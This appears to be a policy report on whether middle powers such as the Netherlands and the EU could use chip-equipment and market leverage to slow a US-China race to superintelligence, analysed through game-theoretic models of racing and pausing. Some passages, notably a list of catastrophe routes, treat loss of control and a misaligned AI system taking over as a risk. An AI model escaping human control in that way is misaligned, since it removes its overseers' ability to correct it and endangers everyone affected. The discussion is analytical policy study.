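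Two American rules give the United States this reach. Under the *de minimis* rule, it claims control over a foreign product that contains more than a set share of controlled American parts, and for some ASML machines it has set that share at zero. Under the foreign direct product rule, it claims control over goods that foreigners make using American technology or software. ASML can't easily avoid either rule, because it builds EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy and its subsidiary Cymer makes the machines' light source in California.

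A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would go much further. It would cover all DUV immersion machines and the servicing of machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. As introduced in April, it gave allies 150 days to match American restrictions before the United States imposed them directly. If an ally complied and later relaxed its rules, the American controls would return. Companies that defied the controls could lose access to American technology, pay fines or have assets seized, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. In early December, Congress was deciding whether to attach a version with an eight-month deadline to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes.

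The Dutch have lobbied hard against US chip curbs targeting ASML's sales. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to argue that such controls should be voluntary (The Straits Times, *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*). He has since said that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", where ASML has its headquarters. ASML's finance chief thinks a full servicing ban could cost the company 14 to 15 per cent of its revenue. The middle power with the strongest chokepoint in AI is therefore using its influence in Washington to assert a right to sell and keep a customer, and nothing in its conduct suggests that it wants to slow AI.

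These rules restrict where ASML may sell, but they can't force it to sell to anyone. A Dutch government that wanted to slow the Americans could ban exports to TSMC, Samsung and Intel without breaking American export law. Washington would probably respond by withholding Cymer's light sources and other parts. Dylan calls this "mutually assured destruction at best", since ASML could then no longer build EUV machines for anyone.

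The risk of American retaliation is a good reason for the Dutch not to threaten an embargo if they want better access to AI. It is a weaker objection if they want to slow AI, because the retaliation would complete the embargo. The Dutch would then have to withstand any further American retaliation in trade, finance or security, and the embargo would work only if the United States couldn't rebuild the machines from the parts it already controls.

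ASML may become the main limit on the supply of AI chips as demand grows. A government could slow the company's expansion without announcing an embargo, by refusing building permits or failing to connect new sites to the grid. The Dutch government did the opposite in 2024, when it promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and other improvements around Eindhoven to keep ASML growing in the Netherlands.

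### Market access and the AI Act

The EU's second source of leverage is its market, which it tries to use mainly through the AI Act. Most middle powers have nothing comparable. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the provisions they mapped in twenty jurisdictions were in binding law, and that almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate models can act on what they find.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations carries systemic risk. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers models well below the frontier.

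The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the European market. The Commission has had these powers for four months, so we know little about how it will use them, because its contested cases against large companies usually take years.

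A fine would probably not slow a leading laboratory. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre more than $500 million. If the cost rises in proportion to size, a site ten times as large would lose more than $5 billion, so a developer would do better to pay the fine than to delay for a year. Forcing a model off the market is a stronger threat, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research and development before they go on sale, so the threat would have little effect on work on a model kept in-house.

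The EU has delayed other parts of the law. Its Omnibus amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. They postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. They did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models. US pressure doesn't fully explain the delay, because European companies had complained about cost and technical standards were late. But the delay gives developers some reason to hope that the EU will be lenient with its other rules.

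In August 2025 Trump openly threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. Losing access to chips would make it harder for Europe to build the AI "gigafactories" it is trying to build. Barth and Eisl (2026), in *Relearning the Language of Power*, count the continued threats against EU digital rules among the ways Washington pushes Europe into subordination.

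European rules have delayed European releases. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data-protection regulator raised questions. In 2024, Meta said it would keep a model that handles both images and text out of the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. The main obstacle in both cases was data protection rather than the AI Act, and both companies kept developing AI elsewhere. Meta also refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025 and continued building models.

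No European rule appears to have delayed a training run. The Act may still have changed how laboratories test models, since most of the leading American ones signed the code's safety chapter. Christoph, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, thinks the EU could change frontier models themselves if it specifies its requirements early enough. That would make models safer and slow their development slightly. Conditions on market access have so far done little to slow AI worldwide, and they have made Europeans wait longer for products.

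### What retaliation would cost

A middle power that used either lever against American developers would probably face tariffs first. The amounts of trade at stake explain much of Dutch behaviour. ASML earned about €10.8 billion from China in 2025, whereas the EU exports more than €500 billion of goods a year to the United States. Losing Chinese sales to please Washington hurts one company badly, but a trade war with America could harm nearly every exporter in Europe.

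Washington could also cut off access to AI models, as it briefly did for all foreign users in June 2026, according to Winter-Levy and his co-authors. This threat grows as foreign hospitals, banks and armed forces come to rely on American systems. A cutoff would also cost American laboratories their foreign revenue, which would slow AI a little if the cutoff lasted. A government that wanted a slowdown might accept this in principle, but its voters would notice the broken services first.

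For middle powers, the worst consequence would be losing American protection. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan hold three of the strongest positions in the supply chain, and all three count on American forces to deter attack. A Small Wars Journal article concludes from the cases of Finland, Taiwan and North Korea that being economically indispensable can't protect a state without military strength behind it. European states have less to fear from China's army but rely on America against Russia. Fear of superintelligence would have to be very strong to outweigh the danger of military attack.

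China can retaliate too. When the Netherlands took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, Beijing restricted exports of chips that carmakers needed. China also has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity to refine rare earths. IO+ reports that under decrees China issued in 2026, a foreign company risks severe punishment if it breaks a contract to obey another country's sanctions. If the MATCH Act passes, ASML may have to break either American or Chinese law. A coalition trying to slow both countries would put many more companies in that position.

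Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if a leading power can't easily replace what it supplies, would lose more than the supplier from a cut-off, and can't force it to give in by escalating. ASML meets the first condition. It may meet the second in absolute terms, because American AI companies have far more money at stake than ASML does, but a smaller loss could still do more harm to the much smaller Dutch economy. The third condition isn't met, because the Netherlands couldn't withstand escalation on its own.

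### Acting together

Barth and Eisl count 67 products for which the United States gets more than 80 per cent of its imports from the EU, and 41 for which China does. By their measure, coordinating export controls with Canada would raise Europe's leverage over the United States by 138 per cent, and coordinating them with Japan would raise Europe's leverage over China by 118 per cent.

Their figures come from trade in 2021–2023, and a high import share doesn't prove that a country has no substitute. It may have domestic producers, or other foreign suppliers may be able to expand. Some of the listed products would also be very hard to use as leverage. It is hard to imagine a European government withholding insulin from American diabetics to delay an AI training run. Withholding papermaking machines would upset fewer people, but it wouldn't delay a training run.

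A complete Dutch and German ban could stop new EUV capacity even if every other country kept trading, because one step in chip-making can't replace another. Japanese coatings, for example, are of little use without a machine to print on them. Most embargoes are easier to break, since a single country that keeps selling can replace the goods that the others withhold.

This also gives the other states an excuse not to act. If the Dutch have already stopped exporting the machines, Japan can reason that its own ban would add little, and keep both its sales and its good relations with Washington. South Korea can reason the same way about memory, and it also has to worry that Micron will take its customers. The Netherlands, which has the strongest chokepoint, would then bear most of the retaliation. In 2022 the Dutch asked the Americans to accept losses of their own before the Netherlands would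 restrict ASML, and they would surely ask the same of Tokyo and Seoul.

Advance notice also gives buyers and suppliers a reason to trade before restrictions begin. The rush of sales in late 2023 suited both ASML and its Chinese customers, who by one estimate now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of that year. Conjecture and ControlAI want their coalition to announce red lines and penalties well before it applies them. Developers and chipmakers would then know what to stockpile, and suppliers would have a last chance to sell it to them.

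## When restraint pays in a single race

A coalition that threatens a superpower with sanctions is trying to change the superpower's calculation, so it helps to know what the superpower would choose without the threat. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, is one way to work this out. The modeller lists what each side gets from every combination of choices, then looks for combinations in which neither side would do better by changing only its own choice.

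Models of AI races go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had rival teams decide how much safety to give up for speed. In that model, a disaster could be no worse for a team than complete defeat. Edward Roussel of KU Leuven and his co-authors drop this restriction in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a preprint from May 2026. In their model, two superpowers each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause.

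### How the model works

Five quantities determine what each superpower can expect:

- **Δ, the capability gap**, is how far the leader is ahead. Zero means the two are equal.
- **W, the winner's advantage**, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- **C, the cost of losing control** of a superintelligence, falls on both states whoever built it. Its unit is the value of winning safely, so C = 3 means a loss three times as large as the prize.
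- **σ (sigma), uncertainty**, determines how far an advantage in capability or speed decides the winner. The higher it is, the more luck matters.
- **s, the safety level**, is the chance that the winner keeps control of what it built. A state that pauses has s = 1. A state that races has s = 0.85, which leaves a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe.

The 15 per cent comes from surveys of AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. It is a reasonable placeholder, but nobody has measured the real risk.

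A state's expected payoff, the average over all outcomes weighted by their probability, is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is its own safety level and r is its rival's. If the state wins, it gains 1 if it keeps control and loses C if it doesn't. If the rival wins and keeps control, the state gets 1 − W. If the rival wins and loses control, the state suffers C all the same. Racing lowers s but makes winning more likely, and the size of that boost depends on (1 − s)/σ.

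When W is 1, a payoff of zero means living under the rival's domination. C then measures how much worse a catastrophe would be than domination, which is partly a value judgment.

### Two equal rivals

Suppose the superpowers are equally capable, σ is 0.1 and W is 1. If both race or both pause, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins about 82 per cent of the time.

A state whose rival is pausing can pause too, for an expected payoff of 0.5 and no risk of catastrophe. If it races instead, it wins safely 69.5 per cent of the time but causes a catastrophe 12.3 per cent of the time. Its expected payoff is then 0.695 − 0.123C, where a win is worth 1 and C is the loss from a catastrophe. Pausing is the better choice if C is at least about 1.59.

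If the rival is racing, pausing achieves much less. It reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12.3 per cent, because the reckless rival will probably win. It also cuts the state's own chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent. C would have to be at least about 8.86 to justify pausing.

| C | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
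| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Each does what it expects of the other |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

*Payoffs to one state. Own arithmetic from the formula of Roussel and colleagues, with Δ = 0, σ = 0.1, s = 0.85 and W = 1.*

At C = 1, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. At C = 3, they have a trust problem, since each would pause if it were sure the other would. Only C = 10 makes a state better off pausing without any assurance about its rival.

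A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, perhaps because the winner has promised to share some of the benefits, the two thresholds fall to about 0.81 and 5.91. A government would then pause alongside its rival even if it thought losing control would be somewhat less bad than winning would be good.

More uncertainty helps even more. With W back at 1, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.76 and 2.16. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formula somebody always builds it, and a larger σ only makes the winner harder to predict. So the result doesn't show that governments that doubt superintelligence is possible would be more willing to pause.

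### A leader and a laggard

When one superpower is ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, in which only the leader pauses. Suppose Δ is 0.2 and the other values stay the same. The leader then wins 88 per cent of the time if both race or both pause, so it has little to gain from racing. The laggard can raise its chances from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. Both race if C is below about 1.35, only the leader pauses if C is between 1.35 and 3.56, and both pause above that.

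This matters for middle powers that help the United States restrict China's access to chips. A wider American lead would make it less risky for the United States to pause, but China would have to fear catastrophe more before it stopped too. The United States would also have to want to use its lead for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended in 2024 that America race to build a lead and then use part of it to make superintelligence safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about keeping superintelligence under control.

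### What a penalty would have to cost

The model contains no third party that could punish a state for racing. This report adds one to work out how large a penalty would have to be to stop a superpower from racing if it sees no extra harm in losing control (C = 0), the two superpowers are equal, and the winner takes everything.

If the rival pauses, racing yields 0.695 and pausing yields 0.5, so the penalty for racing must be worth at least 0.20 of a safe win. If the rival races, racing yields 0.425 and pausing yields 0.182, so the penalty must be at least 0.24. A coalition that can't count on either superpower to pause first needs the larger penalty and must be ready to impose it on both.

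Fear of losing control would reduce the penalties a coalition needs to impose. At C = 1, the penalty needed against a state drops from 0.20 to 0.07 if its rival is pausing, but only from 0.24 to 0.22 if its rival is racing. So warnings about AI do little to reduce the sanctions a coalition needs once both superpowers are racing.

These figures are fractions of the prize, so a larger prize requires a larger penalty. Suppose sanctions cost a superpower 3 per cent of its GDP every year for five years, or 15 per cent of one year's GDP in total. They would stop it from matching a racing rival only if it valued a safe win at less than about seven months' GDP. If it valued winning at ten years' GDP, the penalty would have to be worth almost two and a half years' GDP. Trade sanctions are very unlikely to cost a superpower that much, which supports the earlier doubt that an embargo could stop one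 that believes in superintelligence.

Sanctions also have to do their damage during the race, because a superpower that won outright could probably make other countries lift them. If a superpower faced the penalty only after losing, the penalty would have to be slightly larger than the prize itself to deter it from racing, because it would lose to a pausing rival just 18 per cent of the time.

Measures that make racing less effective look more promising than measures that only penalize it. Suppose middle powers withheld chip-making equipment from any state that raced, and this cut a lone racer's chance of winning from 82 to 68 per cent. The extra penalty needed to deter racing would fall from 0.20 to 0.08 if the rival paused, and from 0.24 to 0.10 if the rival raced. This is a reason to prefer export bans on scarce equipment to tariffs, provided the bans take effect in time. Reducing the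 prize would also help. With W at 0.7 and no embargo, the required penalties are about 0.10 and 0.16, so a credible promise to share the benefits could make modest sanctions more effective.

### A pause that still ends in superintelligence

The preprint's model compares a reckless race with a careful one, although the paper's title refers to a moratorium. When both states pause, their chances of winning still add up to 100 per cent, so one of them builds superintelligence, only more carefully. The results therefore don't apply directly to the proposal from Conjecture and ControlAI that nobody build superintelligence at all.

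To model a real ban roughly, suppose each superpower values the present world at 0.5, halfway between being dominated and winning, and that a state that broke the ban would certainly finish first. Breaking it would be worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so the ban would hold only if C were at least 2.33, compared with 1.59 for the careful race. If the superpowers valued the present world at 0.8, a C of 0.33 would be enough. A ban is therefore easier to keep among states that are fairly content with their position than among states that hope superintelligence will transform it.

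The model also makes pausing perfectly safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give good reasons to doubt this. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- A misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions, takes over.
- A group uses an obedient system to dominate everyone else.
- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting there first.
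- Rapid change causes one disruption after another until society breaks down.
- People hand over decisions to AI little by little until they can't take them back.

Technical work on controlling AI would by itself remove only the danger of a misaligned system. Removing the other dangers also requires political agreements and adaptable institutions, which take time to develop. A pause would provide some of that time, but two governments could use it to solve the engineering problem and leave the political ones unsolved. If careful development carried a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of none, and everything else in the case of equal rivals stayed the same, the thresholds would rise from 1.59 and 8.86 to about 2.7 and 13.8.

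The model doesn't include middle powers as players. Roussel and colleagues think two players are a fair simplification today because computing power and talent are so concentrated, but they expect additional players to leave less room for restraint. Extending their formula to three equal states supports this. The threshold for pausing rises from 1.59 to 2.45 when everyone else pauses, and from 8.86 to about 12.2 when everyone else races. A third contender makes each state less likely to win by waiting, and Leicht's proposed laboratory could become that contender.

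### Why RAND expects acceleration

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, gives a less hopeful picture. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives A, while the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers misuse and great-power war as well as loss of control.

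When both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore adds 0.5 − x to a country's chance of being first, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust problem if c is larger. With the 18 per cent chance from the earlier example, and with A = 1 and B = 0, the left-hand side is 0.32. Both countries would then accelerate if the shared cost were less than about a third of the prize.

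The report says incentives will favour acceleration until countries can coordinate on the basis of a shared understanding of the risks. This is a judgment about how governments currently see the race, and probably a sound one for Washington. It doesn't follow from the inequality, because Abraham and colleagues don't estimate A, B, c or x. In their model, mutual restraint is stable if the danger is large enough. The countries also choose again in each round until AGI arrives, so the returns on intermediate progress matter too.

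RAND's model differs from the one by Roussel and colleagues most importantly in what caution achieves when the other side is already racing. In RAND's model, both countries incur c as soon as either accelerates, even if the cautious country finishes first. Slowing down alone therefore lowers a country's chance of winning without preventing c, so it is never worthwhile, however large c is. In the Roussel model, a cautious winner keeps control of its system, so caution still removes some of the danger, and a state that fears catastrophe enough will pause alone.

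The Roussel model seems more realistic for loss of control, since that risk depends mainly on how the winner built its system. RAND's treatment fits war better, because a race can lead to war whoever is ahead. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, the race might continue after one state has built a superintelligence. A reckless loser could then still cause a catastrophe, so the winner's caution would reduce the risk less than it does in the model.

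The RAND version is harder for a coalition of middle powers. Fear wouldn't reduce the penalty needed to deter a country whose rival was already accelerating, so the penalty alone would have to outweigh the whole gain from speed.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma and argue that its payoffs are wrong. In their first table, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the added danger, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not achieve a decisive advantage. They raise the payoff when neither races from 3 to 5 because cooperation and deterrence can reduce the risks further. The result is a trust problem, in which mutual restraint is the best outcome and neither side gains by breaking it.

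Only the order of these numbers matters. With the first change alone, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, so the argument for restraint depends on at least one of the other two changes.

They give several reasons to doubt that winning would bring a decisive advantage. If AI improves gradually, a state may need a very large lead to dominate a rival with slightly weaker systems. Such leads are hard to keep, because rivals can steal a model, train their own models on its outputs, or sabotage the project. In 2025, no leading laboratory could reliably keep out a determined intelligence service. A sudden acceleration in AI research might still produce a large lead, but it would also make the new systems harder to control, and then perhaps no government would hold the advantage. These are strong reasons, but a government could accept them all and still decide that a 20 per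 cent chance of being dominated was too high.

*The Manhattan Trap* also arrives at a trust problem, but it accepts that AI could give a decisive advantage, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question. In the terms of the Roussel model, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that W is smaller than governments think, while *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a high W comes with a high C, because a system that could defeat a superpower could also defeat its owner. An official who rejected one of these claims might still accept the other.

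In all four of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's tables, a state whose rival races does better by racing too. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless, and argue that no government is ever certain of this. A state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race, and agreements with inspections and penalties can make it less likely still. They mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but say the penalties would have to be very strong.

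Beliefs about China are therefore crucial. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that Beijing is trying to beat America to superintelligence, and argue that the talk of a race comes mostly from the United States. They also take Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China as evidence that the United States isn't consistently racing either. But a government would want to hide such a programme, so the lack of public evidence is only a weak sign that China isn't racing. If Rendall and colleagues are right, the superpowers could be closer to a trust problem than their rhetoric suggests, and a middle power that helped each verify what the other was doing might achieve more than one that threatened sanctions. The agreement among these papers shouldn't count for too much, because Leonard Dung co-wrote the Roussel model and both papers against racing.

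### How bad a government thinks defeat would be

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite open letters from scientists, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up since November 2023. Two of the co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind one of those letters. The trend is real, but none of this evidence shows that C has passed 1.59 in Washington or Beijing. Because C is relative to the prize, it rises only if fear grows faster than ambition, which Trump expressed as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The same progress in AI can increase both the fear and the ambition.

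Even governments that agreed perfectly about the probabilities might disagree about which outcome is worse. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might think as some did during the Cold War, when the slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. An official who considers foreign domination as bad as extinction has a C of zero when W is 1. No warning about the size of a catastrophe would persuade such an official to pause. Between equal rivals, stopping that government would take a penalty worth a fifth to a quarter of everything it hoped to win.

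## Whether repeated games can displace ideology

In a race that happens only once, an official who would rather risk extinction than lose to an adversary has no reason to hold back. But governments deal with one another for decades, and what one does this year affects how others treat it next year. If those future consequences made restraint worthwhile even for a hostile government, its convictions would matter less. The theory of repeated games describes when this works, and it gives more reason for optimism about bargains among middle powers than about the race between the superpowers.

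### How retaliation sustains restraint

In each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two states choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each receives a reward R. If both defect, each receives a smaller payoff P, for punishment. If only one defects, it receives the temptation T, which is larger than R, and the other receives the lowest payoff. If the states play only one round, both defect.

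Suppose they play indefinitely, and each cooperates until the other defects once, then defects for ever. A defector gains T − R immediately and loses R − P in every later round. How much those losses count depends on its discount factor, δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 that says how much it values the next round against the present one. Cooperating for ever is worth R/(1 − δ), and defecting now is worth T + δP/(1 − δ), so cooperation lasts if

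δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 10, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 7/9, or about 0.78. A government that values next year's payoff at 95 per cent of this year's easily meets the condition. If the relationship has a chance q of ending after each round, the effective discount factor falls to δ(1 − q), and the same government will cooperate only if q is below about 18 per cent. A leader who cares only about his own time in office, and has a one in four chance of losing it each year, would defect.

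Repetition gives governments a reason to be patient, but it doesn't determine what they want, and their convictions still affect the payoffs. If ministers found cheating shameful enough to lower T from 10 to 4, a discount factor of 0.33 would be enough to sustain cooperation. If T stayed at 10 but they disliked the other side so much that cooperating was worth only 2 to them, they would need a discount factor of 0.89.

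Abraham and colleagues stress that retaliation also requires somebody to notice the defection. A state that could train a forbidden model in secret for five rounds would collect T five times, and in this example even a discount factor of 0.95 would then be slightly too low to sustain cooperation. False alarms are dangerous too, because under permanent retaliation a single one would end cooperation for good. Milder penalties avoid that problem but deter less.

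Middle powers dealing with one another meet these conditions fairly well. EU members bargain constantly over budgets, trade and farming, and few expect the union to end soon. A member that accepted an American offer to leave an AI coalition could lose goodwill in all of these areas. If that loss lowered P from 1 to −2, the discount factor needed to keep the member loyal would fall from 0.78 to 0.58. This partly answers Leicht's worry about defection, but only if the other members are willing to let a quarrel over AI damage their other relations.

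### A supplier whose patron may stop needing it

The chance that a relationship ends matters most to a state that supplies chips or chipmaking machines. Suppose an ally delivers these goods every year, and in return its patron keeps sharing its best AI models. The patron could accept this year's delivery and withhold the models, but it would risk losing next year's delivery. Once the patron can make the goods itself, that risk no longer gives it a reason to keep sharing.

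With the payoffs above and a discount factor of 0.95, the bargain fails if the patron could replace South Korean memory chips in three years on average, because the chance that its need ends is then about a third each year. The bargain holds if replacing Dutch lithography machines would take seven or eight years, which puts the yearly chance at about 13 per cent. The payoffs are invented, so the comparison between the two cases is more useful than either result.

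Superintelligence could also end the relationship. Suppose that each year the patron has a 10 per cent chance of replacing the supplier and an independent 10 per cent chance of building a system so powerful that the patron no longer needs allies. The bargain would survive either risk alone, but together they raise the chance that the relationship ends in a given year to 19 per cent, which is just enough to break the bargain.

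A known end date is worse, because the patron has no reason to keep its word in the last round. The supplier expects this, so it has no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies all the way back to the first round. Few governments reason that far ahead, but a patron that announces when its own factories will open tells its supplier when the bargain will end.

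A patient supplier may then want to use its leverage early, because it would otherwise face many years of dependence. Leicht expects middle powers to cut off the chip supply only after AI has badly damaged them, but a supplier that sees its importance fading might act sooner.

### When one round can decide everything

In the examples so far, a defector gains only a larger payoff for a while. In a race to superintelligence, it might win outright.

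Take T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Without the possibility of winning, cooperation would need a discount factor of only 0.5, so it looks secure. It is worth 30 in total. Now suppose that defecting also brings a chance w of permanent victory, which pays 10 in every later round and is therefore worth 100 when it begins. If the attempt fails, both sides defect from then on, and the defector's future is worth 10. Defecting is worth

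5 + 0.9 × [100w + 10(1 − w)]

This is more than 30 once w exceeds about 20 per cent.

More patience barely helps, because a patient state also cares more about the permanent prize. If victory is still worth 10 a round, even a state that values the future almost as much as the present will defect once its chance of winning is above 22 per cent. Above that threshold, more patience makes cooperation harder. With a 30 per cent chance of winning, the gain from defecting rises from 2.7 at a discount factor of 0.5 to 8.3 at 0.9.

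Economists have long known that concern for the future can make conflict worse. Winning now can save a state years of paying to guard against its rival. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) found that the parties in their model of conflict waste more when they value the future more highly, when resources can grow faster, and when fighting is more effective. A government that expects AI to transform growth and warfare would think all three conditions apply. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) tested a related model in the laboratory and found that open conflict becomes more likely as the future becomes more important. The experiment shows that the effect occurs among real people as well as in theory, though people playing for money in a laboratory may behave differently from governments.

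The RAND model of a race between two countries also has a repeated version, in which the arrival of AGI ends the game. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect the returns from ordinary AI progress. Call these G for each country if both keep to the cautious pace, H for each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. The other symbols are the same as in the single race: A and B are the values of being first and second, c is the shared cost of haste, and x is a cautious country's chance of beating a faster rival. If a single defection makes both accelerate permanently, the condition for restraint given by Abraham and colleagues can be rearranged as

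c + [p/(1 − p)] × (G − H) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − H)

The left side is what a country loses by provoking permanent acceleration, and the right side is what it gains from one round's head start. Suppose being first is worth 100 more than being second, x is 0.18, and G, H and F are 3, 1 and 5. In a single race, restraint is stable only if c exceeds 32. If the race is repeated, a c of 10 is enough as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about 35 per cent. Even with no shared danger, restraint lasts if that chance is below about 18 per cent.

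So repetition can support restraint while AGI is distant, but less so as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues keep the probability constant, though they acknowledge that it may change as technology advances. If both countries expected the probability to pass the limit in, say, 2029, backward induction would start to undermine their restraint before then.

The condition also depends heavily on G being larger than H, which is doubtful. Faster progress brings new products and customers, so two accelerating countries may earn more in the meantime than two cautious ones. A threat to accelerate would then be a poor punishment, and only the shared danger would hold the countries back.

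Middle powers could influence these returns because they are among the customers. In the example without shared danger, if a round is a year, raising G from 3 to 4 would raise the highest yearly chance of AGI at which restraint can last from about 18 per cent to 23. Lowering F from 5 to 4 would raise that limit only to 19 per cent, because a country accelerates alone for just one round before its rival responds. A coalition would therefore get more from a lasting reward for mutual restraint, such as guaranteed access to its markets, than from a penalty of the same size on the first country to break it, though neither would help much if AGI were close.

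Another RAND author, Root (2026), is more pessimistic about repeated play. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a single prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" produced by AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation can become possible only when he includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, loss of control or the spread of AGI to other actors.

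The two RAND papers can be partly reconciled, because repetition helps cooperation when the main threat is losing a valuable relationship but can hurt it when each round is another chance to cripple the opponent. The cooperation Root describes, however, would support nonproliferation, which usually means keeping a technology away from other states. Middle powers hoping for a deal between the superpowers might therefore get one intended mainly to exclude them.

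Shared danger may not be enough either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race to AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which striking first pays only if victory is worth more than

[I + (1 − π)D]/π

π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate, D is the damage from that retaliation, and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is one half, victory must be worth more than 102 to justify an attack. If π is one tenth, it must be worth more than 910. More destructive weapons therefore make each side more willing to wait. The paper argues that AGI offers no such protection, because the winner would dominate the loser too completely for the loser to retaliate. It adds that a state which waits does nothing to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe.

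That last claim holds only if the rival will race just as recklessly either way. If danger builds up with each round of racing, as in Root's final model, a state that holds back may reduce the danger a little each time. A government's view of its rival therefore largely determines which paper it will find more convincing.

### Whether costs wear down beliefs

Another, less formal argument is that experience gradually pushes ideology out of foreign policy. The best-known version is in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. Waltz argues that no higher authority protects states from one another, so those that look after themselves badly suffer, and others imitate the ones that do well, a process he calls competition. For example, other powers copied Prussia's military staff system after its victories over Austria and France.

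His second process is socialisation, the pressure to behave as other states do in order to deal with them. The Bolsheviks took power in Russia in 1917 expecting to do without ordinary diplomacy. By 1922 they were attending an international conference in Genoa and behaving much like other countries' diplomats.

Applied to AI, the argument is that if a government rejected foreign models on principle, its companies would fall behind those in neighbouring countries, and eventually its ministers would change course or voters would remove it. Governments have changed course this way in economic policy. France's Socialists came to office in 1981 with a programme of nationalisation and higher spending, devalued the franc three times in eighteen months, and turned to austerity in March 1983. President Mitterrand was presumably still a socialist, but the economic harm came quickly and everyone could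 see it.

States seldom die, which is a problem for the argument. Waltz himself noted that they die far less often than companies. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) counts many violent deaths among states since 1816 but very few after 1945. A rich country can therefore act for a long time on a belief that makes it poorer, and so can a poor one whose rulers don't need to win elections. Cuba's government kept its economic system through six decades of American embargo.

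Elections remove governments whose beliefs have done too much harm, but ministers who have learned from their mistakes also lose office. The next cabinet may have to learn the same lesson again, and other states can't be sure it will keep its predecessor's promises.

Governments may also have too few rounds to learn from. If superintelligence arrives within five years, most democracies will hold only one or two national elections before then. And a few governments may treat an issue as sacred, so a better offer only hardens their position.

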